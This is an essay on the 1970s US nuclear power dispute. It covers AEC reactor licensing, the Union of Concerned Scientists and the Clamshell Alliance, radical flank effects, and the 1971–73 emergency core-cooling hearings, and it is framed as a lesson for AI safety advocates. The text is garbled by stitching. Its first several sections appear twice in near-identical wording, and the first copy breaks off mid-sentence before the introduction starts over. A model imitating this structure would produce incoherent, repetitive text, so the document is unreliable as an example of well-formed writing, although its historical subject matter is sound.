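# The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Clamshell Alliance: expert critics and site occupiers in the fight over US nuclear power

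## Reactor licensing, the two groups and the question of radical flanks

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and the Clamshell Alliance were two of the groups that fought over nuclear power in the United States in the 1970s. UCS grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its members argued in hearings and published reports that the government had not shown its reactors to be safe. The Clamshell Alliance was a New England coalition whose members walked onto the construction site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and let the police arrest them. One question is what each group changed in nuclear policy, and another is whether the site occupations made it easier or harder for the expert critics to get a hearing. AI safety researchers have some reason to care about the second question, because protest groups now work on the same concerns as they do.

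### How a reactor got its licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting civilian reactors and protecting the public from them. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), the official historian of the agency that later took over regulation, judged these jobs incompatible in many ways.

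In January 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than water-cooled plants, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it had too little information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The agency refused to show the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and in August the commissioners approved the permit three to one. Congress responded in 1957 by making the expert committee permanent and requiring that its licensing reports be public and that every reactor application have a public hearing. The AEC disliked all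 three changes but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted.

By the 1970s licensing had two stages. A utility first applied for a construction permit, submitting a safety report that contained only preliminary designs. The agency's staff and the expert committee reviewed the report separately, and a licensing board then held a public hearing. The board had three members, usually a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. It needed only "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public, so the design could be unfinished and some safety questions could be settled later. When the plant was nearly complete, the utility applied for an operating licence, and the agency held a hearing at this stage only if somebody asked for one. Section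 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which a federal appeals court quoted in *Brooks v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), required the agency to grant a hearing to any person whose interest the decision might affect, and to admit that person as a party. An intervenor was a citizen group or government that became a party in this way or in the hearings at which the agency wrote its general rules.

In the spring of 1971 Dan Ford, a recent Harvard economics graduate who was studying the costs of electricity, came across an AEC notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. It gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. According to the chapter *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, no newspaper had picked it up. Ford wrote to the Boston papers, the *Globe* ran a short article that left out the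 deadline, and a reporter referred him to the chairman of UCS. The petition was filed hours before the deadline.

Hansell (1982), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, set out the rules for would-be intervenors from his experience as a former assistant attorney general of Illinois. People who lived or worked within thirty or forty miles of a plant could generally intervene, and an environmental group could do so on behalf of members who did. Each intervenor had to file "contentions" in advance, listing the specific points it meant to dispute and some basis for each. The agency's staff and the utility then tried to narrow them. Boards did not normally hear attacks on the agency's own rules, so anyone who thought a rule was itself unsafe had to ask for a separate rulemaking. Intervenors could call witnesses, cross-examine the utility's and the agency's, and appeal. Lawyers and expert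 witnesses cost money, and a case could run for years.

Hansell noted that, as of 1982, the regulators had never refused a power plant its licence, and the courts rarely second-guessed them on technical matters. He still thought intervention could be worthwhile, mainly because staff who expected cross-examination did more careful reviews. Intervenors found that the Browns Ferry plant, which a fire had crippled for months, had one room for its control cables, not the two the utility had claimed. At the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma, they drew attention to a permit that would have let radioactive material into a river three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. He thought the best time to intervene was the construction stage, before the utility had spent its money, but the two-stage system tended to push the hard questions into the second stage.

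Meanwhile the AEC was losing public trust. Utilities bought 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By Walker's figures, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The agency fared badly in disputes over radiation limits, the heated water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers, environmental reviews, and emergency cooling, the dispute that made UCS known. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry to think of the AEC as a referee and to stop expecting it to fight the industry's battles.

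Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over promoting nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating it. Critics had asked for this for years, but the immediate push came from President Nixon, who wanted plants licensed faster after the Arab oil embargo. Hansell thought the NRC still acted as the industry's partner. Walker gives the regulators more credit, including for safety requirements they imposed against the industry's wishes, though he writes as an NRC employee.

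### The scientists, the Clamshell and the local litigants

UCS began as a protest against the Vietnam War and the arms race. In late 1968 students at MIT called for a research strike, and the physicist Kurt Gottfried, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, rewrote their statement so that senior professors might sign it. Fifty did, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments, and the text is now the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). On 4 March 1969 staff and students stopped research for a day of talks, the group's first public event. Its members spent the next two years writing popular explanations of the technical case against anti-ballistic missiles, multiple warheads and chemical and biological weapons, and then a study of Boston's air pollution. Reactors were the group's third subject, and it came to them more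 or less through Ford. In 1971 he took up reactor safety with the physicists Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie and with Ian Forbes, the only nuclear engineer among the four.

The Clamshell Alliance dates from July 1976, when some 60 to 75 activists met and adopted a Declaration of Nuclear Resistance. Local people had already campaigned against the Seabrook plant for several years, and the new coalition opposed every nuclear plant in New England. It used direct action, such as occupying a site, instead of petitioning officials. The occupations were also civil disobedience, since the occupiers openly broke the trespass law, without violence, and accepted arrest. They trained and made decisions in affinity groups of about 5 to 20 people, and the whole organisation worked by consensus. Protesters elsewhere copied the model, including the Abalone Alliance in California.

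Most of the people who fought Seabrook through legal channels were local, so UCS was not the Clamshell Alliance's moderate counterpart there. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, based in Brattleboro, Vermont, began legal work against the plant in 1973, arguing that the site and design were unsafe and the electricity unnecessary. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League also took the NRC to court. Hansell lists both groups' cases, the Coalition's in 1978 and the League's in 1979, among those the NRC won because judges deferred to its technical expertise. If the occupiers changed how New Hampshire officials treated more moderate opponents, the League and the Coalition would have felt the effect first. UCS was based in another state and worked on reactors in general, so the occupiers could have affected it only through Washington, the national press or its donors.

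"Moderate" describes methods and, to some extent, aims. In *Political Legitimacy and the Dynamics of Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, Williams places UCS among the groups that lobbied, backed ballot measures and intervened in hearings, and that never seriously attacked industrial society or representative government. The direct-action groups wanted a more participatory and decentralised order, and he argues that they went outside the official channels because those channels had no room for such a demand. Williams writes in a Marxist tradition, and he does not test this interpretation against alternatives. It is at least plausible that some people gave up on the hearings, since none ended in a refusal.

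### What a radical flank can do

The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea of a radical flank effect in the 1980s, based on the American civil rights movement. The effect occurs when a movement's more radical groups increase or reduce the support, access or success of its moderate groups. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) gives the example of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which worked for legal and political change. Many people thought it radical at first, but it looked moderate after the Black Panther Party began armed patrols.

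That shift is the contrast mechanism, in which the moderates gain without changing. A second mechanism is pressure to bargain. A company or official who would rather concede nothing may settle with the moderates to end a crisis or avoid a larger defeat. Grandy and Hiatt cite the office-supply chain Staples, which faced protests and a boycott by the Rainforest Action Network over deforestation in Indonesia and chose to work with the milder Environmental Defense Fund. Radicals also bring attention. Reporters who come to cover the arrests may want someone to explain the engineering, and scientists with a report ready are well placed to do it.

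The same attention can do damage through guilt by association if the public or the press stops telling the groups apart. Grandy and Hiatt mention a study of British animal rights campaigns in which the media portrayed moderates and radicals in the same negative light. There can also be backlash, in which people who dislike the tactics turn against the goal, and everyone who shares it loses money and goodwill. Polarisation shrinks the middle, though average support for the cause may not change at all. A governor who might once have accepted a safety change on its merits starts to see it as a point for the other side. None of these mechanisms, good or bad, requires the two groups to cooperate or be in contact, only that the same official, editor or donor has both in mind.

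Which way the effect runs may depend on the regulator. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, and found that where regulators had wide discretion, protest combined with formal objections hurt the companies that wanted licences. Where regulators had little discretion, the combination helped the companies. They argue that officials with room to choose have to answer to the public for the choice, so protest threatens their reputation, and the formal objection gives them something they can act on. Nuclear regulators, with their "reasonable assurance" and case-by-case judgements, look like the first kind, which would favour the scientists. I would not lean on this heavily, though: 

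## Reactor licensing, the two groups and the question of radical flanks

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and the Clamshell Alliance were two of the groups that fought over nuclear power in the United States in the 1970s. UCS grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its members argued in hearings and published reports that the government had not shown reactors to be safe. The Clamshell Alliance was a New England coalition whose members walked onto the construction site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and let the police arrest them. One question is what each group changed in nuclear policy, and another is whether the site occupations made it easier or harder for the technical experts to be heard. AI safety researchers have some reason to want the answer to the second question, since protest groups now share their concerns.

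### How a reactor got its licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the three jobs of making nuclear weapons, promoting civilian reactors and protecting the public from them. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), the official historian of the agency that later took over regulation, judged these jobs to be in many ways incompatible.

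In January 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the water-cooled plants of the day, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it had too little information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The agency refused to show the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and in August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Congress responded in 1957 by making the expert committee permanent, making its licensing reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC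 disliked all three changes but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted.

By the 1970s licensing ran in two stages. A utility first applied for a construction permit with a safety report that contained only preliminary designs. The agency's staff and the expert committee reviewed the report separately, and a licensing board then held a public hearing. The board had three members, usually a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. It needed only "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public, so the design could be unfinished and open safety questions could be left for later. When the plant was nearly complete, the utility applied for an operating licence, and this stage included a hearing only if somebody asked for one. Section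 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, quoted by a federal appeals court in *Brooks v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), required the agency to grant a hearing to any person whose interest the decision might affect, and to admit that person as a party. Citizen groups and governments that became parties this way, or in the hearings at which the agency wrote its general rules, were called intervenors.

In the spring of 1971 Dan Ford, a recent Harvard economics graduate who was studying the costs of electricity, came across an AEC notice in the *Federal Register* that gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. According to the chapter *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, no newspaper had reported it. Ford wrote to the Boston papers, the *Globe* ran a short article that left out the deadline, and a reporter put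 him in touch with the chairman of UCS. The petition for a hearing was filed hours before the deadline.

Hansell (1982), a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, set out the rules for would-be intervenors in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*. People who lived or worked within thirty or forty miles of a plant generally got in, and an environmental group could get in on behalf of members who did. Each intervenor had to file "contentions" in advance, the specific points it meant to dispute, with some basis for each. The agency's staff and the utility then tried to narrow them. Licensing boards did not normally hear challenges to the agency's own rules, so anyone who thought a rule was unsafe had to ask for a separate rulemaking. An intervenor could call witnesses, cross-examine those of the utility and the agency, and appeal. Lawyers and expert witnesses cost money, and a case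 could run for years.

Hansell noted that, as of 1982, the regulators had never refused a power plant a licence, and the courts rarely second-guessed them on technical matters. He still thought intervention could be worthwhile, mainly because staff who expected cross-examination did more careful reviews. In one of his examples, intervenors found that the plans for the Browns Ferry plant, which a fire had crippled for months, showed one room for electrical cables, not the two the utility had claimed. In another, they drew attention to a permit for the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma that would have let radioactive material into a river three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. He thought the best time to intervene was the construction stage, before the utility had sunk its money into the plant, but the two-stage licensing system tended to leave the hard questions to the second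 stage.

The AEC was losing public trust. Utilities bought 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, by Walker's figures, the agency's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by about 50 per cent. It fared badly in disputes over radiation limits, the heated water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers, environmental reviews, and emergency cooling, the issue that made UCS known. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry to stop expecting the AEC to fight its battles and to think of it as a referee.

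In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Energy Research and Development Administration, which promoted nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulated it. Critics had asked for this for years because they didn't want one agency doing both, but the immediate push came from President Nixon, who wanted faster plant licensing after the Arab oil embargo. Hansell thought the NRC still behaved as the industry's partner. Walker gives the regulators more credit, including for safety requirements they imposed against the industry's wishes, though he writes as an NRC employee.

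### The scientists, the Clamshell and the local litigants

UCS began as a protest against the Vietnam War and the arms race. In late 1968 students at MIT called for a research strike, and according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, the physicist Kurt Gottfried rewrote their statement so that senior professors might sign it. Fifty did, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments, and the text survives as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). The group held its first public event on 4 March 1969, during a day-long research stoppage and teach-in. Over the next two years its members wrote popular explanations of the technical case against anti-ballistic missiles, multiple warheads and chemical and biological weapons, and then a study of Boston's air pollution. The group then turned to reactors, largely through Ford, who took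 up reactor safety in 1971 with the physicists Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, and with Ian Forbes, the only nuclear engineer of the four.

Some 60 to 75 activists formed the Clamshell Alliance at a meeting in July 1976, where they adopted a Declaration of Nuclear Resistance. Local people had already campaigned against the Seabrook plant for several years, and the new coalition opposed every nuclear plant in New England. It used direct action, which means acting on a target oneself, for instance by occupying a site, instead of petitioning officials. The occupations were also civil disobedience, since the occupiers broke the trespass law openly, without violence, and accepted arrest. They trained and made decisions in affinity groups of about 5 to 20 people, and the whole organisation worked by consensus. Protesters elsewhere copied the model, including the Abalone Alliance in California.

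The local opponents of Seabrook had their own litigants, so UCS was not the Clamshell Alliance's moderate counterpart there. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, based in Brattleboro, Vermont, had begun legal work against Seabrook in 1973, arguing that the site and design were unsafe and the electricity unnecessary. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League also took the NRC to court. Hansell lists both groups' cases among those the NRC won because judges deferred to its technical expertise. If the occupiers changed how New Hampshire officials treated more moderate opponents, the League and the Coalition would have felt the effect first. UCS was based in another state and worked on reactors in general, so any effect on it had to come through Washington, the national press or its donors.

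"Moderate" describes methods and, to some extent, aims. Williams, in *Political Legitimacy and the Dynamics of Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, places UCS among the groups that lobbied, backed ballot measures and intervened in hearings, and that never seriously attacked industrial society or representative government. The direct-action groups wanted a more participatory and decentralised order, and Williams argues that they went outside the official channels because those channels could not accommodate such a demand. This is an interpretation that draws on a Marxist tradition, and he does not test it against alternatives. But the hearings never ended in a refusal, so it is at least plausible that some people gave up on them.

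### What a radical flank can do

The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea of a radical flank effect in the 1980s by studying the American civil rights movement. The effect occurs when a movement's more radical groups increase or reduce the support, access or success of its moderate groups. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, illustrate it with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. People at first thought its tactics for legal and political change were radical, but the same tactics looked moderate after the Black Panther Party began armed patrols.

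That shift is the contrast mechanism, in which the moderates gain without changing. Another mechanism is pressure to bargain. A company or an official that would rather not concede anything may settle with the moderates to end a crisis or avoid a larger defeat. Grandy and Hiatt cite the office-supply chain Staples, which chose to work with the milder Environmental Defense Fund after the Rainforest Action Network protested against it and boycotted it over deforestation in Indonesia. Radicals also bring attention. Reporters who come to cover the arrests may want somebody to explain the engineering, and scientists with a report ready are well placed to do it.

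The same attention can do damage through guilt by association, if the public or the press stops telling the groups apart. Grandy and Hiatt mention a study of British animal rights campaigns in which the media portrayed moderates and radicals in the same negative light. Backlash occurs when people who dislike the tactics turn against the goal, and everyone who shares it loses money and goodwill. Polarisation reduces the number of people in the middle, though average support for the cause may not change. A governor who might once have accepted a safety change on its merits starts to see it as a win for the other side. These mechanisms, good or bad, can operate without cooperation or contact between the two groups, as long as the same official, editor or donor has both in mind.

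Whether radical protest helps or hurts moderate critics may depend on how much discretion the regulator has. Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, and found that radical and moderate tactics together hurt companies seeking licences where regulators had wide discretion, but helped them where regulators had little. They argue that officials with discretion must answer to the public for their decisions, so protest threatens their reputation, while a formal objection gives them something they can act on. Nuclear regulators seem to have wide discretion, since they apply a "reasonable assurance" standard and judge case by case, which would favour the scientists. This inference is loose because the study covers dams rather than reactors, its data start a decade after the Clamshell's first occupation, and the tactics it counts as radical include ordinary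 protests and boycotts.

### Signs of standing, and the problem of cause

Whether the scientists gained or lost depends on their standing, meaning the weight that regulators, courts, journalists and the public gave to their claims. (This is separate from legal standing, the right to bring a case.) Nobody can measure standing directly, but five signs of it can be traced through the 1970s and 1980s: admission to hearings, agency action on a group's claims, use by the press, trust among the public and other scientists, and members and money.

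Admission to a licensing hearing is weak evidence on its own, since almost any neighbour of a plant qualified. It is stronger evidence when the board admitted a group without that claim, because the main test then was whether the group could help to build a sound record. Agency action is better evidence, but agencies also act to quieten critics they believe to be wrong. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, claimed that the permitted radiation dose would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if the whole population received it. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC. In June 1971 the agency nevertheless proposed to cut permissible releases about a hundredfold. According to Walker, it did so partly to weaken its critics' appeal.

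One test of a group's standing with the press is whether reporters quoted it as a source on the engineering or only as a party to the dispute. An expert trusted by one audience can be distrusted by another. After hearing a radiation expert from a government laboratory debate an AEC critic, one student remarked, "Dr. Bond sounds good but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Members and money are the easiest measures to count and probably the hardest to interpret. *In profile* (Physics Today, 2009) reported that UCS had 80,000 members and 130 staff when it turned forty, but by then the group was also campaigning on global warming.

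If some of these signs rise after an occupation, the occupation may have had nothing to do with it. Distrust of the AEC was already growing by the summer of 1971, five years before the Clamshell existed, and Walker traces part of it to the Vietnam War and a general loss of faith in government and science. Such a trend wins critical scientists an audience and also brings recruits to a site occupation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 would likewise have sent reporters to UCS without any occupation at Seabrook. The scientists may also have helped to produce the protest, since citizen groups lacked a respectable technical basis for their fear of a catastrophe until UCS published on reactor accidents in 1971.

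Better evidence would be a memo, a ruling or a donor's letter that gives the protest as a reason. The next best would be a comparison of two plants, or two periods, that were alike in most respects except for the occupation, but American nuclear power offers few such pairs. The Bailly plant, about twenty miles from Chicago, shows how hard it can be to separate causes in a single case. Intervenors opposed its construction permit and lost. The utility later cancelled the plant anyway, and Hansell can only list the reasons together: a reduced need for power, rising costs and mounting doubts about the site.

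## The emergency core-cooling hearings, 1971 to 1973

The dispute that made UCS known ran from the spring of 1971 to December 1973. It was over whether the AEC had good evidence that the emergency core-cooling system (ECCS), which floods a reactor core with water if the core loses its normal coolant, would work. No one had yet occupied a reactor site in the United States, so these years serve as a baseline in which occupiers neither helped nor harmed UCS's standing.

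### What happens when a core loses its coolant

The core of a large reactor of the period held about a hundred tons of uranium in ceramic pellets, stacked inside tens of thousands of thin tubes about twelve feet long. The tubes, called cladding, were made of a zirconium alloy. At full power the centres of the pellets reached about 4,000°F (2,200°C), and high-pressure water flowing past the tubes carried off the heat and kept the cladding at around 600°F (315°C).

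The engineers' worst case was a complete break in the largest pipe of the cooling system. Water would rush out of both broken ends, a phase they called the blowdown. The chain reaction would then stop by itself, because it needs water to slow the neutrons. But the radioactive products of earlier fission would keep giving off heat, and that heat alone could melt the core.

The core would be damaged well before anything melted. As the cladding heated up, the fuel rods would swell and burst, and swollen rods could block the channels that the emergency water had to pass through. Hot zirconium in the cladding also reacts with steam. The reaction produces more heat and hydrogen gas, which can explode, and it makes the cladding brittle enough to shatter. If the core collapsed into rubble, it would be much harder to cool.

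The ECCS had to get water back over the core within about a minute. If it failed, according to the chapter *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, the core would start to melt within minutes, go through the six-inch steel wall of the reactor vessel within an hour, and go through the concrete floor of the containment building within about a day.

Until the mid-1960s the AEC had counted on the containment building to hold whatever escaped from the core. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how it lost that confidence. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, one of the research centres that contractors ran for the AEC, became the first official body to say publicly that a melting core might break through containment. Preventing a meltdown now depended on the emergency cooling system, and nobody had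 tested one in a reactor under accident conditions.

The AEC planned to test emergency cooling at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small reactor it was building at its testing station in Idaho, where researchers would break a pipe on purpose. The project was delayed by a weak contractor, a change of design, strict quality rules, tight budgets and the agency's preference for the breeder reactor, which was meant to make more fuel than it used. In 1967 the contractor expected to run the first tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the AEC was talking of late 1974. The first test of a large pipe break with a nuclear core took place in December 1978.

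### The Idaho tests

While they waited for LOFT, the Idaho researchers ran four tests in November and December 1970 on a much smaller rig that they called semiscale. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. The computer programs that engineers used to design cooling systems predicted that this water would reach the core. Instead, steam pressure in the vessel held it back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The researchers reported "little or no cooling".

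The test could not establish that a real emergency core-cooling system would fail. The model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor. The rig had a single loop of coolant piping, while commercial plants had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer other routes to the core. The rig imitated the pressurised-water reactors built by Westinghouse and two other firms, and its results applied only partly to General Electric's boiling-water design.

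The tests were evidence against the computer programs. Nobody had tested a full-size system, so the AEC relied on programs of the same kind for its confidence that one would work. One of the scientists involved said they felt fairly sure they could flood a core but could not quantify the margin of safety.

Oak Ridge researchers also reported troubling results that winter from heating fuel rods until they failed. Industry experiments had suggested that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but the researchers found that it might swell by more than 100 per cent. Manufacturers held that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (1,480°C). At Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F and after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F, so the time a rod spent hot mattered as well as the peak temperature.

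The AEC set up another task force, under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer, and tried to keep the results to itself. It did not tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseers in Congress, until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Hanauer discovered that the laboratory had dismantled the semiscale rig and had no money to rebuild it, and that eight of the twelve researchers on that part of the programme were about to lose their jobs. The *Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May 1971.

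On 19 June, while Hanauer's group was still divided and its study unfinished, the AEC announced the Interim Criteria, its provisional rules for judging whether an ECCS was adequate. A plant's owner had to show by calculation that in the worst pipe break the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C), that no more than 1 per cent of it would react with steam or water, and that water would cool it before it turned brittle. The calculation had to assume that the plant would lose all the emergency water injected during the blowdown, an assumption drawn from the Idaho tests. A few plants would have to run below full power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point 2 in New York.

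Walker thinks the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty applications were pending, the licensing boards wanted guidance, and the Joint Committee was about to open hearings on licensing delays. He calls the outcome a public relations disaster. He adds that the critics tended to leave out the crudeness of the semiscale rig, other tests that had gone as predicted, the cautious assumptions in the rules, and how unlikely such a pipe break was.

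### From Pilgrim to Oak Ridge

While preparing for the hearing on the Pilgrim plant, UCS heard about the semiscale tests from Businessmen for the Public Interest, a Chicago group that was backing interventions around Lake Michigan. Ford, Kendall, MacKenzie and Forbes began learning what an ECCS was for. Kendall, who became the group's chief expert on the subject, later admitted that at this stage he was unsure of even the basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

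They released their report at a press conference in July 1971. To estimate the consequences of an ECCS failure, they scaled up the AEC's own 1957 study of reactor accidents to match the larger plants then starting operation. They calculated that on a night when a layer of warm air trapped the radioactive cloud near the ground and a light wind carried it along, it could kill people up to 75 miles downwind in a strip as much as two miles wide. They asked the AEC to stop issuing operating licences until it had settled the cooling question, and they wanted a qualified independent group to assess the plants already running. NBC and CBS both carried the story that evening. In Walker's view, the report added nothing new on emergency cooling but explained the problem in terms the press could follow.

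At Pilgrim, Boston Edison answered that its plant met the Interim Criteria, so UCS had to challenge the criteria themselves to get any further. That meant disputing the technical judgement of an agency with a quarter of a century of reactor research behind it, and UCS had to do it without Forbes, who had returned to full-time teaching.

The three who remained had a reasonable strategy. They understood the physics in the AEC's calculations, if not the engineering, and they could undermine its case by finding one weak assumption, without matching everything the AEC knew. They found one quickly. The calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape, but in the Oak Ridge experiments rods had swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted 2,300°F. In October 1971 UCS published a critique arguing that the temperature limit was too high, that the computer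 programs were "highly inadequate", and that criteria which assumed an intact core meant very little.

In November Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie went to Oak Ridge to meet the people whose data they had been using. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's figures that about 85 per cent of the fuel rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a coolant channel, and he wanted to know whether he was using the data properly. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, reported the visit to Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC. Trauger wrote that Kendall was using the data correctly, within the limits of its accuracy, and that the visitors knew the published literature intimately.

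The visitors were surprised to find that the Oak Ridge researchers largely agreed with them. The researchers also resented the AEC's decision to cancel the fuel-rod experiments in June 1971, soon after the awkward results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at the laboratory, protested that no one really knew what would happen in a core that had lost its coolant.

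Walker's account of the laboratory scientists is more guarded. He writes that some of them privately shared some of UCS's reservations about the Interim Criteria but did not endorse the "alarmist language" of its reports. Cottrell's staff doubted that the temperature limit would always keep the cladding from turning brittle, and they offered to help the AEC improve the criteria, whereas UCS wanted the AEC to stop licensing reactors.

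### A bargain over the hearing

By late November 1971 intervenors were raising emergency cooling in hearings on at least four plants: Pilgrim, Point Beach in Wisconsin, and Shoreham and Indian Point 2 in New York. On 30 November the AEC gave notice of a single national hearing on the Interim Criteria, probably to avoid arguing the same issue plant by plant. The usual account attributes the national hearing to a ruling by the Indian Point board, before which Ford had questioned witnesses, but the board did not tell the AEC of its serious doubts about the criteria until December, after the notice.

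In a letter of 9 December to the AEC's director of regulation, the Chicago lawyer Myron Cherry (1971) described an offer that he and other intervenors' lawyers had made. They would take their attacks on the criteria out of the individual licensing cases, pool their requests for documents and share the cross-examination. In return they wanted something close to a trial, with sworn witnesses, a decision based on the transcript, the AEC's relevant documents a month in advance, and the power to summon experts. They also wanted a law professor or an experienced judge to preside. Cherry complained that the intervenors had few technical people, and that UCS members and others he needed were busy with the separate hearings. He threatened to sue, though he said the lawsuit would be wasted effort.

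The AEC agreed to allow cross-examination and to base its decision on the hearing record, but it refused to let the intervenors subpoena documents or people, a power that parties in local licensing cases had. When the hearing opened in January 1972, the intervenors could question any witness the AEC or the industry called, but could not compel anyone else to appear. To bring out dissent inside the agency, they needed insiders who were willing to talk.

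### Dissent inside the agency

The board consisted of AEC employees. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the parties as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizen groups. UCS was the coalition's technical arm. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, a later account, reports that the hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

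The first dispute was over whether Ford could question witnesses on the engineering. Kendall and the other scientists had teaching and research to do, so the Intervenors proposed Ford as their "technical interrogator". Lawyers for the manufacturers and utilities objected that he was unqualified. Ford conceded that he had never studied physics at college but said he could still ask the right questions. One board member called him an "instant expert", but the board let him take part provisionally because the Intervenors said they had nobody better.

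The objection had some weight, since a man who had read about the subject for a year could not have designed or certified a cooling system. But his job in the hearing was only to know what the AEC's own documents contained and notice when a witness departed from them.

The AEC would not let its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards appear, and it withheld the committee's formal review of the Interim Criteria. The committee later answered the Intervenors' written questions under oath, in October 1972 (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972). But when Cherry threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency overruled the board and released most of the other documents he had requested.

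One of them was a memorandum that Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that assessed how safety systems performed, and his deputy Robert Colmar sent to Hanauer's task force on 1 June 1971, less than a month before the Interim Criteria took effect. The task force intended to prescribe how each manufacturer should run its computer programs and then to license plants on the results. Rosen and Colmar rejected the idea altogether. They argued that the programs had so far shown that nobody could predict how an ECCS would perform well enough to license a plant on the prediction.

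Both men later testified. Rosen submitted an eighty-page critique and said that the AEC was disregarding the advice of a significant portion, and more likely a majority, of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff. Colmar said he had known about the deficiencies since February 1970, when he was correcting Westinghouse's misreading of its own programs, nine months before the Idaho tests. He wanted reactor power reduced somewhat until there were better experiments, and he called the Interim Criteria "a triumph of hope over reason".

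The task force itself was divided. When Cherry asked whether any members present could not personally support the official testimony, Norman Lauben, who had worked under Rosen, reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that an ECCS that passed the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the programs fell by 20 per cent, a change that other witnesses put within the uncertainty of measurement. Hanauer disagreed, but when Cherry asked him whether he or Lauben understood that area better, he said that Lauben did.

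The Oak Ridge researchers testified in March. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist whose fuel-rod work the AEC had cut off, had submitted mild written testimony, but on the stand he criticised the criteria sharply and said that many colleagues in the laboratories and at headquarters shared his concerns. When Cherry asked him to support this, he took out a list of twenty-eight names, including Cottrell's, and read it into the record. The Intervenors then produced a letter that Cottrell had sent to AEC headquarters in December, in which he said that he and his colleagues were not certain the criteria would give the "reasonable assurance" the agency promised. One of Cottrell's superiors had since asked for the letter back, describing it as a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not a draft.

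The strength of the twenty-eight names as evidence against the AEC depends on what those people would have said themselves. Rittenhouse said they had too many reservations for him to dismiss, but that does not mean they wanted reactors to close. Nobody polled the AEC's safety staff, so Rosen's "majority" was an informed guess.

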